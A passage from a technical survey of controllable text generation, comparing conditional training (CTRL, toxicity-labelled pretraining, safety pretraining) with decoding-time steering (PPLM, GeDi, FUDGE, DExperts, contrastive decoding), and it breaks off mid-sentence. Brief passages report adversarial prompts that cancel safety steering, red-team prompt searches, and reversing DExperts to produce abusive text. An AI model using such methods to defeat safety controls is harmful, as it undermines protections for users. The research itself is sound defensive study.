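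Training CTRL occupied 256 cores of Google's specialised chips for about two weeks, so the amount of computation was a fair objection to it. The objection was weaker against training in general, because fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computation than pretraining one, as Zandie and Mahoor acknowledged. Ziegler and colleagues changed GPT-2's style with only 5,000 comparisons. Training also happens once, whereas PPLM needs extra computation at every generation step. Which approach takes less computation overall therefore depends on how much text the user wants and how often the wanted attributes change.

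### Control outside the training domains

Because CTRL's labels came from the sources of its text, each attribute was tied to a source. Ratings appeared only after the "Reviews" code, so CTRL learned from "Rating: 5.0" how a satisfied Amazon customer writes. It had no code for a cheerful tone in other kinds of text, such as an account of a council meeting.

Keskar and colleagues found that some codes worked in combinations absent from the training data. They put the code for a diet forum before a prompt in the format of the translation data, and CTRL produced matching lines of English and German about losing weight. They also began a post for the politics forum in French, and CTRL continued in French. These two selected samples show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it fails. Castillo and colleagues, however, say that existing conditional methods "only steer within restricted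 domains", which they attribute to the limited range of labels. If they are right, the problem lies more in the labelling than in conditional training, and a classifier can label any sentence, whatever its source.

### Steering away from something

Conditional training can steer a model away from an attribute if the unwanted text appears in training with its own label. Even CTRL allowed this, because its training data included reviews labelled by rating, and a user who chose a rating of 5.0 was steering away from the one-star reviews. Liu and colleagues therefore overstated their objection in *DExperts* that training approaches can steer towards an attribute but not away from one.

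Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested conditional training on toxic text. They trained a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of nearly every one, depending on its score. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker and gave both markers zero probability from then on. The model could learn grammar and facts from toxic sentences while learning that such sentences follow the "bad" marker.

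The classifier gave the ordinarily trained model's output an average toxicity of 0.0141, and the conditionally trained model's output 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues ran similar experiments on leaks of personal information and on badly formatted Python code. Discarding the bad documents before training was competitive with conditional training, and did better on the Python task. But in the personal information and Python experiments, discarding documents moved the model's predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method did. Closeness to GPT-3's predictions was their main proxy for general ability.

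Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the feedback could wait until after pretraining. On their scale, the rate of personal information leaks was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 when the markers began halfway through, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. This supports labelling early, but the classifier that labelled the training sentences also judged the output, so the model may partly have learned that classifier's quirks. They also tried fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because they could not get competitive results, so they did not show that labelled pretraining beats well-executed RLHF. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, it kept finding prompts that produced worse output through all ten rounds.

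The paper by Korbak and colleagues is good evidence that alignment research borrowed from controllable generation, because it cites both CTRL and the work of Ficler and Goldberg as sources for conditional training. But Korbak and colleagues borrowed the technique, not the division between training and decoding. They were interested in the contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning, which are both kinds of training.

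Work since 2025 has continued the idea with larger models. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on data in which a warning marker had been inserted at 5% of token positions in harmful text. During generation, a modified beam search estimates how likely the marker is to follow each partial text, discards the half with the highest risk, and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability. The marker is used only to identify text to avoid, and the user never requests harmless text by name. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same marker and search to study how early in pretraining safety measures should begin.

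Maini and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text and 43.8% for one pretrained on only the safest text, perhaps because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding examples of refusals, moral lessons and harmful text rewritten with explanations lowered the rate to 20.0%, and the full method with markers lowered it to about 8%. When they added the markers only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. They credit the difference to the early markers, but the ordinary pretraining apparently also lacked the rewritten text and refusals, so the markers' timing may explain only part of it.

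Castillo and colleagues tried to solve the problem of fixed codes at the same time. They replaced the pair of markers with 844 signals from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often describe. Each signal can be on, off or unspecified for a stretch of text, so a user can ask for less of any feature as easily as for more. The signals enter the three-billion-parameter model through a separate network that the prompt cannot alter. When an attacker added text to the prompt to cancel the steering, the model kept 92% of its score for expressing the requested concept. Two ordinary models of similar size, steered by a written instruction, kept 26% and 19%.

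The gap was smaller in a closer comparison, for which Castillo and colleagues used the same steered conversations to fine-tune an older model to follow steering instructions in its prompt. The fine-tuned model showed stronger steering than their own model before the attack and kept 85% of its score afterwards. The difference was clearer with a second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, which defeated the steering for 21 of 47 concepts on the fine-tuned model and 2 of 37 on their own.

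The computation needed for labelling may limit this approach. Korbak and colleagues expected labelling to take little computation compared with pretraining, because a small classifier can do it. Castillo and colleagues had to run a four-billion-parameter model over their text to find the features. This took 5–10% of their total computation, but only because they reused the same labelled text nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text to pretrain without repeating any would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

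## Steering with a classifier during decoding

A developer can use a classifier to influence each token the base model generates, instead of training the model on control codes. PPLM (2019), GeDi (2020) and FUDGE (2021) all work this way. They approximate Bayes' rule at each token by multiplying the base model's probability for each candidate by a classifier's score.

Suppose the base model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the classifier gives them scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.18, 0.05 and 0.15, which rescale to about 0.47, 0.13 and 0.39. The token that was least likely is now the most likely. Raising the scores to a power above 1 makes the steering stronger. Squaring them gives about 0.67, 0.02 and 0.31. A power of 0 gives back the base model, and a very large power picks the highest-scoring token almost regardless of how well it fits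 the sentence.

Steering with a classifier is much harder with a real vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and at each step an ordinary classifier would have to be run on the text so far once for every possible next token. It would also have to classify unfinished text.

### Classifiers in a beam search

An earlier method kept the cost down by scoring only a few candidates. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, wanted to improve recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model whose long texts were often repetitive and self-contradictory. They trained four classifiers, which covered repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice, and ranked partial texts by

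score = log p(text) + λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + …

Each s is a classifier's score and each λ is its weight. This is the formula from *Hafez* with trained classifiers in place of word lists. The system also learned the weights, by comparing the score of its own continuation with that of the human one.

At each step of the beam search, the base model proposed ten next words for each of ten partial texts. The classifiers scored the resulting 100 candidates, and the program sampled ten to keep. Holtzman and colleagues had considered applying the classifiers only to the finished candidates, which would have taken less computation, but those were too similar for choosing among them to help much. Crowdworkers compared the new system's continuations of novels with those from the same language model using ordinary beam search. They preferred the new system in 47% of cases and the ordinary version in 32%.

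Unfinished text is hard to judge because the last few words of a sentence can reverse its meaning. Holtzman and colleagues therefore applied the contradiction classifier only to complete sentences and kept each score until the next sentence ended.

### PPLM

PPLM uses gradients instead of scoring candidates one by one. Dathathri and colleagues adapted it from a method that combined a classifier with an image generator.

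GPT-2 is a transformer, and for every token it has read, each of its layers stores two vectors, called a key and a value. To compute the next token, GPT-2 matches the current position against the stored keys, and the closeness of each match sets how much of the corresponding value it uses. The earlier text affects later tokens only through these stored vectors, so changing them changes what comes next. PPLM generates each token in three steps:

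1. GPT-2 computes the probabilities of the next token as usual, and the attribute model uses the result to compute log p(a|x).
2. A backward pass finds the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to the stored keys and values, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest. PPLM moves the keys and values a small step in that direction, and repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. GPT-2 runs again with the altered keys and values. This gives new probabilities, from which PPLM samples the next token.

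Dathathri and colleagues compare the altered keys and values to "gradual reinterpretations of the past". Later activation-steering methods also edit a model's internal activations.

The simplest attribute model is a list of words on a topic, such as space. p(a|x) is then the total probability that the next token is on the list, and PPLM is designed to raise that total. Related words that aren't on the list become more likely too. In one sample steered towards science, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before it used any listed word. Weighted decoding with the same list can't do this directly, because a bonus for the listed words leaves the relative odds of the other words unchanged.

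For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier that takes the average of GPT-2's internal representations as input. They trained it on movie reviews but used it on openings such as "The potato" and "The country". The classifier's input has to include the next token, but gradients can't pass through the sampling step. PPLM therefore replaces the sampled token with an average of all the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

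PPLM has two defences against strange text that the classifier happens to score highly. The first is its KL term, which has a weight of 0.01 in the quantity that each step optimises. The second acts after the steps are finished, by combining the steered and original probabilities in a weighted geometric mean:

final probability ∝ (steered probability)^γ × (original probability)^(1−γ)

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of γ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Suppose γ is 0.9 and steering has raised a token's probability to 0.1. Before rescaling, the formula gives 0.063 if the token's original probability was 0.001, and 0.032 if it was one in a million. The mean therefore reduces the probability of the least plausible tokens, but only moderately.

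### PPLM against trained models

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL, with weighted decoding, and with a GPT-2 model tuned using Ziegler and colleagues' method to write positive text. Annotators saw texts in pairs and marked whether one, both or neither had the desired attribute. They also rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

| Task | Rival method | Rival has attribute | PPLM has attribute | Rival fluency | PPLM fluency |
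|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | CTRL | 50.0% | 56.0% | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Topic | Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 47.8% | 3.48 | 3.87 |
| Sentiment | CTRL | 76.7% | 70.0% | 3.54 | 3.36 |
| Sentiment | Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 61.1% | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Positive sentiment only | Tuned GPT-2 | 13.3% | 84.4% | 3.31 | 3.68 |

PPLM did about as well as CTRL, even though CTRL has nearly five times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that PPLM steered and was trained on labelled text from the start. However, CTRL's text looked more fluent by perplexity, where lower is better: it scored 24.5 on the topic task, against 44.0 for PPLM.

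PPLM's win over the tuned GPT-2 is weak evidence about tuning on human preferences in general. PPLM's sentiment score varied between 61.1% and 84.4% depending on which method it was compared with, so the annotators seem to have judged each text partly against the other one in the pair. An automatic sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of the tuned model's texts as positive, compared with the annotators' 13.3%. The prompts may also have been unsuitable. Ziegler and colleagues tuned their models to continue passages from books, and a perplexity of 217 suggests that this one did badly with fragments such as "The potato".

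PPLM also had help from a method much like best-of-n. In all these comparisons, Dathathri and colleagues generated several steered texts and kept the one that the attribute model scored highest. They tested the two parts separately against unsteered GPT-2:

| Method | Right topic | Right sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Picking the best of several samples | 15.8% | 41.5% |
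| Gradient steering | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Both | 51.7% | 73.7% |

Steering with gradients produced nearly all of the improvement in topic control. For sentiment, it did no better than picking the best unsteered sample, and the large gain came from steering and then picking the best sample. A plausible explanation is that steering makes good samples more common, so the selection step has more of them to choose from.

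Dathathri and colleagues also steered away from toxicity by following the gradient of a toxicity classifier downwards. The share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6% on opening strings that other researchers had designed to provoke racist text from GPT-2. The results were less clear when the prompt was just the name of an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

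Weighted decoding scored no better on sentiment than unsteered GPT-2, so Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing a model's internal activations was more effective than reweighting its output probabilities. Results from GeDi and FUDGE cast doubt on this conclusion, because both methods reweight the output probabilities and both did better than PPLM in their developers' tests. The earlier weighted decoding baseline probably did badly because of how it scored the tokens.

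### GeDi

Krause and colleagues found a way to get a classifier's score for every token in the vocabulary at once. They used a model trained on control codes, like Keskar and colleagues' CTRL, as the classifier. Such a model gives the probability of every possible next token in a single pass, so running it once per code is enough to classify all 50,000 continuations.

They took a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and fine-tuned it on texts labelled with a wanted code c or an unwanted code c̄. During decoding, this guide model runs twice for each token, once with each code. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class is

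p(c | x₁, …, xₜ) = p(x₁, …, xₜ | c) / [p(x₁, …, xₜ | c) + p(x₁, …, xₜ | c̄)]

Suppose the text so far is equally probable under both codes, and the guide gives "delightful" a probability of 0.02 after the positive code and 0.002 after the negative one. The score for "delightful" is 0.02 / 0.022, or about 0.91. A guide trained on movie reviews might also give "cinematic" a high probability, but under both codes, so the word's score would be about 0.5 and it would gain nothing over other neutral words. Comparing the codes cancels out whatever the two classes of training text have in common.

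In practice, Krause and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for the length of the text, by raising them to a power that shrinks as the text grows. They then combined the score with the predictions of the base model, which was GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2:

p(next token) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(c | text so far + next token)^ω

GeDi sets the exponent ω to 30, which raises the probability of a token with a score of 0.9 by a factor of about 34 relative to a token with a score of 0.8. The length adjustment partly offsets this by reducing each new token's effect on the score. GeDi also removes many of the lowest-scoring tokens.

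Language models used as classifiers tend to be less accurate than models trained only to classify, so Krause and colleagues trained the guiding model on a mixture of the usual next-token prediction loss and a loss for identifying the right label.

Their sentiment experiment is unusually informative about training and decoding because it tested the same network in both roles. They fine-tuned the network on movie reviews, then used the openings of 50 book chapters as prompts. In one condition, the network wrote the text itself, as in conditional training. In the other, it only guided GPT2-XL. Annotators rated how positive and how book-like the results were on five-point scales, and judged whether they resembled a movie review.

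| Method | Code | Positivity | Book-like | Resembles a movie review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model writes | positive | 3.36 | 2.92 | 61% |
| Fine-tuned model guides GPT2-XL | positive | 3.65 | 4.19 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned model writes | negative | 2.15 | 2.68 | 65% |
| Fine-tuned model guides GPT2-XL | negative | 1.98 | 4.02 | 7% |

The fine-tuned model turned the novels into movie reviews when it generated the text itself, but when it guided GPT2-XL, the text still read like a book and control of sentiment was slightly stronger. GPT2-XL is larger, which probably explains some of the improvement, but size alone is unlikely to explain the movie reviews. CTRL had the same trouble with book text. Its rating codes came from Amazon reviews and had no useful effect, with positivity scores of 2.86 for the five-star code and 2.90 for the one-star code. PPLM scored 3.53 when steered towards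 positive text and 2.62 towards negative text, which is weaker control than GeDi's, especially on the negative side.

GeDi reduced toxicity without an obvious loss of quality. Human ratings of toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 3, fell from 1.45 for GPT2-XL alone to 1.17 with GeDi, while ratings of linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4.

### Scoring a text before it is finished

A method that scores the text so far instead of the finished text can give tokens the wrong probabilities, as a two-token example shows. Suppose the first token can be A or B, each with a probability of 0.5, and neither shows any sign of the attribute. The method scores them equally, so A stays at 0.5. But the finished text has the attribute with a probability of 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B. The base model therefore writes a text that starts with A and has the attribute 5% of the time, and one that starts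 with B and has the attribute 25% of the time. Given that the finished text has the attribute, the correct probability of A is 0.05/0.30, or 1/6.

A method that scores only the current token gives A and B the same score, so the probability of A stays at 0.5. Half of its texts therefore continue with A, after which an ending with the desired attribute has a probability of only 0.1. The method must then either force an ending that is unlikely under the base model, which may make the text less fluent, or produce text without the attribute.

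PPLM has this weakness because its gradient considers only the next token. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) addressed it by changing how the classifier was trained. Yang and Klein cut off each labelled text at every position and gave each beginning the label of the whole text, so a text of 20 tokens supplies 20 training examples. In the example with A and B, 10% of the training texts that start with A would be labelled "good", as would 50% of those that start with B. The classifier would learn scores of 0.1 and 0.5, and multiplying these by the base probabilities and rescaling gives A its correct probability of 1/6. In reinforcement learning terms, such a classifier is a kind of value function.

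The calculation is correct only if the training texts resemble the base model's output, because the chance that a text ends well depends on who or what writes the rest. For two of their three tasks, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from their base model, GPT-2. During decoding, FUDGE scores only the base model's 200 most probable tokens, multiplies each token's probability by its score and samples from the result.

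In the first task, GPT-2 was given the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet and had to write a second line that rhymed, had the right metre and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate small classifier for each requirement and added up their log-probabilities. After a first line ending in "fear", FUDGE wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Without "pretty", the rhyme would have fallen on the eighth syllable instead of the tenth.

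A rule-based checker passed 44% of FUDGE's lines, 21% of those from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and none from PPLM or unsteered GPT-2. It passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, mostly because it applied modern pronunciation and a narrow definition of rhyme. PPLM's classifiers take GPT-2's last layer of internal representations as input, which apparently contain little usable information about rhyme and metre, while FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself. PPLM's score of zero therefore doesn't prove that looking ahead is essential.

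The topic task is closer to a fair comparison. Yang and Klein used the same seven topics and word lists as Dathathri and colleagues, but trained FUDGE's classifier to predict whether a given word would appear anywhere later in the text. Crowdworkers judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, against 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE's as slightly more fluent, at 4.16 against 4.05. PPLM was run without its step of picking the best sample, so the comparison tests only the steering. Besides looking ahead, FUDGE also had a classifier trained on millions of samples, while PPLM had only the word list.

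Simple weighted decoding added a fixed bonus to the listed words and often just repeated them. Its fluency rating was 2.50, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

FUDGE also beat fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model was a weak baseline. Yang and Klein trained it on samples from GPT-2 to keep its distribution close to GPT-2's, but they suspected that this amplified GPT-2's tendency to repeat itself. Crowdworkers judged only 24% of the fine-tuned model's texts to be on topic. A model fine-tuned on human writing about each topic might have done much better.

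In principle, GeDi also looks ahead, because its guide learns how probable each beginning is among texts with a given label, and the label describes the whole text. With a perfect guide and the right prior probabilities, Bayes' rule would give the correct 0.1 and 0.5 for A and B. But GeDi trained its guides on movie reviews or online comments rather than on GPT-2's own output, and the length adjustment moves the score further from the exact value.

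As a side effect, the toxicity guide sometimes made GPT2-XL stop in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues thought this happened because the guide could not assign a high probability to a text being non-toxic until the text had ended, which favored ending it early. They fixed the problem by setting the prior probability that the text was non-toxic to about 88%.

Holtzman and colleagues trained three of their four classifiers on beginnings of texts as early as 2018. Those classifiers learned to tell human continuations from machine-written or randomly chosen ones. Since the beginning of a human-written text is itself human-written, the difference between classifying the text so far and predicting what the finished text would be hardly mattered until Yang and Klein applied the idea to attributes such as rhyme, which the beginning of a text may not yet have.

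### How strongly to steer

Krause and colleagues raised the classifier's score to the power of 30, while Yang and Klein left it as it was. They acknowledged that a multiplier would be trivial to add, but objected that the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. Their aim was to sample from the texts that the base model would have written anyway, restricted to those with the attribute. A power of 30 instead favours texts about which the classifier is most certain, and these may be unusual even among texts with the attribute. (Their topic method did include a number chosen by experiment, which controlled how many of the listed words the text was supposed to contain, so it was not entirely free of tuning.)

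FUDGE's translation experiment shows the benefits and limits of this restraint. The experiment steered a Spanish-to-English translation model towards formal English, using a formality classifier trained without any Spanish. The average formality score rose only from 0.45 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a user who needs every translation to be formal. Accuracy, measured by overlap with human translations on the standard BLEU scale, improved slightly from 16.98 to 17.96. A rival system that first translated the sentence and then rewrote it in a formal style reached a formality of 0.96, but its accuracy fell to 7.87 because it lost much of the original meaning, making it unsuitable for a user who needs correct translations.

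### Running costs and what needed training

Krause and colleagues measured the time that each method took to generate texts of 256 tokens with GPT2-XL.

| Method | Seconds per token | Time for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 0.060 | 15 seconds |
| GeDi | 0.095 | 24 seconds |
| PPLM | 3.116 | 13 minutes |

PPLM was about 52 times slower than the base model and 33 times slower than GeDi. Gehman and colleagues measured a larger ratio of 70, with PPLM taking 14 seconds and the unsteered model 0.2, partly because they ran PPLM on a GPT-2 nearly three times the size of the unsteered one. Like GeDi, FUDGE avoids gradients. Yang and Klein generated all 420 of their topic samples in 15 minutes with FUDGE, while PPLM took a few hours.

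The methods differ just as much in what a developer has to train beforehand and how much access to the base model they need.

| Method | What the developer trains | Access to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues' beam search | four classifiers and their weights | next-word probabilities |
| PPLM with a word list | nothing | internal activations and gradients |
| PPLM with a classifier | about 1,000 parameters per attribute | internal activations and gradients |
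| GeDi | a guide model with 345 million parameters | next-token probabilities |
| FUDGE | one or more small classifiers | next-token probabilities |

GeDi's guide needed less than a day of fine-tuning on a single GPU. Even if training took a full day, GeDi's faster generation would make up for that time after about 29,000 tokens compared with PPLM on similar hardware, or just over 110 texts of 256 tokens. PPLM therefore made the most sense for someone who wanted to try many attributes and generate only a little text with each. PPLM also needed gradients, which OpenAI did not provide to GPT-3 users, whereas Krause and colleagues released code for steering GPT-3 with GeDi.

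In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) objected that PPLM and GeDi were "termed plug-and-play" but still required training an external discriminator. This is true of GeDi and of PPLM's sentiment classifier, but not of PPLM with a word list. Their own method also requires no training. The user chooses a word, and the method gives each candidate token a bonus proportional to its similarity in meaning to that word, measured with existing word vectors. The bonus grows as the text gets longer, until the word is certain to appear. PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE can't offer this guarantee, but it only covers properties that depend on the presence of particular words.

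PPLM could also be said to train while it generates. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) describes PPLM's changes to the activations as parameters learned separately for each sample. The paper uses the same technique to rewrite existing sentences, for example from negative to positive, as test cases for other language software. Its method takes about 100 gradient steps, compared with about 10 for PPLM. PPLM discards its changes once the text is finished, so it still counts as a decoding-time method by the parameter test.

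Not all the researchers who developed these methods divided them simply into training and decoding. Yang and Klein sorted earlier work into three groups, ordered by how much they interfere with the base model: fine-tuning, gradient-based methods, and weighted decoding. They put PPLM and FUDGE in different groups, and discussed GeDi alongside the fine-tuned models because its guide is a fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues, writing about the same literature in the same year, used two groups.

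## Steering with expert and anti-expert models

GeDi turns a guide model's predictions into a classifier's score, but DExperts uses no classifier. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one language model, the expert, on text with the wanted attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the unwanted one. They then subtracted the anti-expert's predictions from the expert's and added the result to the base model's predictions. By 2023, alignment researchers were using almost the same formula, with ordinary chat models in place of models fine-tuned on toxic and non-toxic text.

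### The formula

At each step, all three models read the text so far and produce a logit for every token. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new distribution is

p(next token) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the steering strength. In terms of probabilities, the same rule is

p(next token) ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

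Suppose there are three possible tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expert gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the anti-expert gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1/3 for the first token and 2 for the others. With α = 1, multiplying the base probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives about 0.14, 0.51 and 0.34. With α = 2, which squares the ratios, the result is about 0.03, 0.58 and 0.39. The first token goes from most likely to very unlikely. The second stays one and a half times as likely as the third, as in the base model, because the ratio is the same for both.

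A negative α swaps the roles of the expert and the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues used this to steer sentiment in both directions with the same pair of models. In a small trial of rewriting sentences, a negative α turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". Liu and colleagues acknowledged that anyone with a detoxifying pair could also use a negative α to generate abusive text.

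The ratio is unreliable for very unlikely tokens. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of one in a million under the base model, one in 100,000 under the expert and one in 100 million under the anti-expert. The ratio is 1,000, so an α of 2 multiplies the token's probability by a million before normalization. If this token were added to the example above, its final probability would be about one third. Liu and colleagues therefore apply nucleus sampling to the base model and discard every token outside the nucleus before they add the difference. The expert and anti-expert can then change only the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens.

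### Results on toxicity and sentiment

For the toxicity test, Liu and colleagues used online comments that people had already rated. They fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that none had marked as toxic. The expert is useful even when the aim is only to avoid toxicity, because the anti-expert also learns the general style of online comments, and subtracting it alone would penalise that style too. The expert learns the same style, so most of this penalty cancels out.

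The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and α was 2. The table shows the share of 10,000 non-toxic prompts (1,000 for PPLM) for which Perspective API rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic. It also shows the perplexity of the continuations under a larger GPT-2.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.45 |
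| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert writes by itself | 46.4% | 40.61 |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small pair | 11.8% | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large pair | 12.8% | 32.41 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most. When its expert and anti-expert were the same size as the base model, its perplexity was close to DAPT's and much lower than GeDi's. A pair of 124-million-parameter models reduced toxicity about as well, though with higher perplexity. Using the small pair increased GPT-2 Large's time per continuation from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, while PPLM took 25 seconds.

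The non-toxic expert was tested in two roles, much as Krause and colleagues tested GeDi. It barely reduced toxicity when it generated the text itself, but worked well when paired with an anti-expert. This is not quite a fair comparison of training and decoding, because the pair also drew on 160,000 toxic comments that the expert never saw. A fairer comparison would have used a model trained on both sets with labels, similar to CTRL.

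The difference in toxicity was smaller in human judgments than in Perspective API scores. In paired comparisons, crowdworkers judged DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic, and they rated the two as equally fluent. The measures probably differ because the automatic one uses the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, whereas the crowdworkers saw a couple from each model, most of which would have been harmless with or without steering.

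Liu and colleagues also steered Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned log-probabilities for just the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they adjusted those and sampled from them. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. DExperts already discards unlikely tokens, so the 100-token limit did little harm.

The method also needed little data. Fine-tuning the expert and anti-expert on about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the original toxic set, took about three minutes on one GPU and reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. More data reduced it further, but 650 comments are few enough that someone with an unusual definition of harmful text could collect examples by hand.

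Avoiding one attribute doesn't always produce its opposite. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the expert and anti-expert on fewer than 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative film reviews and used an α of 3.2. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, DExperts made 36.4% of continuations positive, compared with 26.8% for GeDi and 14.2% for DAPT. With only the negative anti-expert, 4.4% were positive. An anti-expert alone had worked well for reducing toxicity, perhaps because most text is non-toxic by default, whereas text that isn't negative may be neutral.

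The positive expert alone did best on these prompts, at 43.8%, but it tended to turn everything into a discussion of films. Its perplexity was 64.3, compared with 45.8 for DExperts.

### Why PPLM and DAPT changed places

PPLM beat DAPT in Gehman and colleagues' 2020 tests but did much worse than DAPT in Liu and colleagues' tests a year later. Both groups used RealToxicityPrompts, but they set up the methods very differently.

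| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, unsteered GPT-2 | 48% | 52.0% |
| Toxicity, DAPT | 23% | 36.0% |
| Toxicity, PPLM | 17% | 51.8% |
| Model trained by DAPT | 124 million parameters | 774 million parameters |
| Model steered by PPLM | 355 million parameters | 774 million parameters |
| PPLM's toxicity classifier | the one its developers released | retrained for the larger model |
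| PPLM continuations per prompt | 10 | 25 |
| Tokens PPLM could sample from | the 10 most probable | a nucleus with a threshold of 0.9 |
| PPLM's step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The number of continuations explains only part of the reversal. With 25 continuations per prompt, PPLM's 17% in 2020 would have been at most 37%, well below 51.8%. Chance explains even less, since the margin of error on 1,000 prompts is about three percentage points.

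Sampling from only the ten most probable tokens may have helped PPLM in 2020, because slurs and swearwords seldom rank that high after a harmless prompt. Gehman and colleagues did not include an unsteered model with the same restriction in their main comparison, so it doesn't show how much of PPLM's improvement came from the gradients.

The retrained classifier and the larger step size may also have contributed to PPLM's poor result. Liu and colleagues chose the step size after a search on just 20 prompts. With these settings, PPLM raised the perplexity of the text from 25.45 to 32.58 but hardly changed its toxicity, so it was altering GPT-2's output without making it less toxic. This looks more like a bad configuration than a general failure of steering with gradients, although being so easy to misconfigure is also a practical problem.

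DAPT's results also changed, even though Liu and colleagues followed the earlier method. DAPT cut the toxicity rate by about half on the small GPT-2 but by less than a third on the large one.

Like the 2020 results, the 2021 results are a poor basis for ranking training against decoding. Decoding-time methods ranked both first and last, with DAPT in between, so implementation mattered more than category.

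### Subtracting a small model from a large one

Subtracting one model's predictions from another's can also improve text in general, without a target attribute. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used a large model as the expert and subtracted the predictions of a small model from the same family, called the amateur, without fine-tuning either. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so a token is more likely to be a good choice if the large model gives it a much higher probability than the small one does.

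The score for each token is

log(expert probability) − log(amateur probability)

The expert also generates the text here, so there is no separate base model. In one example, the large model tended to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The small model gave "1961" a much lower probability, so subtracting its scores from the large model's ranked "1961" first.

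Very unlikely tokens cause the same problem as in DExperts. The large model gave the irrelevant token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the small model gave it one nearly 40,000 times lower, so it received the highest score. Obvious tokens, by contrast, can score too low. After "unic", both models gave the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so it scored almost zero. Li and colleagues solved both problems by considering only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token. This removes "NetMessage" and leaves the correct ending of "unicorn" as the only candidate.

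Human judges compared text from contrastive decoding with text from ordinary sampling on news, encyclopaedia articles and stories. They preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling. Its text was somewhat less varied, especially in stories from the smaller expert model.

Contrastive decoding resembles DExperts, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that contrastive decoding came from it. Li and colleagues say their idea came from observing that small models make the same mistakes as large ones, but more often. They also show that one version of their method is equivalent to an objective that a different group, led by Jiwei Li, proposed for dialogue systems in 2016. That version runs one model with the full context and again with only part of it, then subtracts the second set of predictions from the first. Liu and colleagues cite the same 2016 paper among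 earlier decoding-time methods, so DExperts and contrastive decoding could both have drawn on it.

### Subtracting an untuned model from a tuned one

The formula reached mainstream alignment when researchers replaced the expert with a small chat model and the anti-expert with the same model before it had been tuned for chat. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this emulated fine-tuning. One of their examples is

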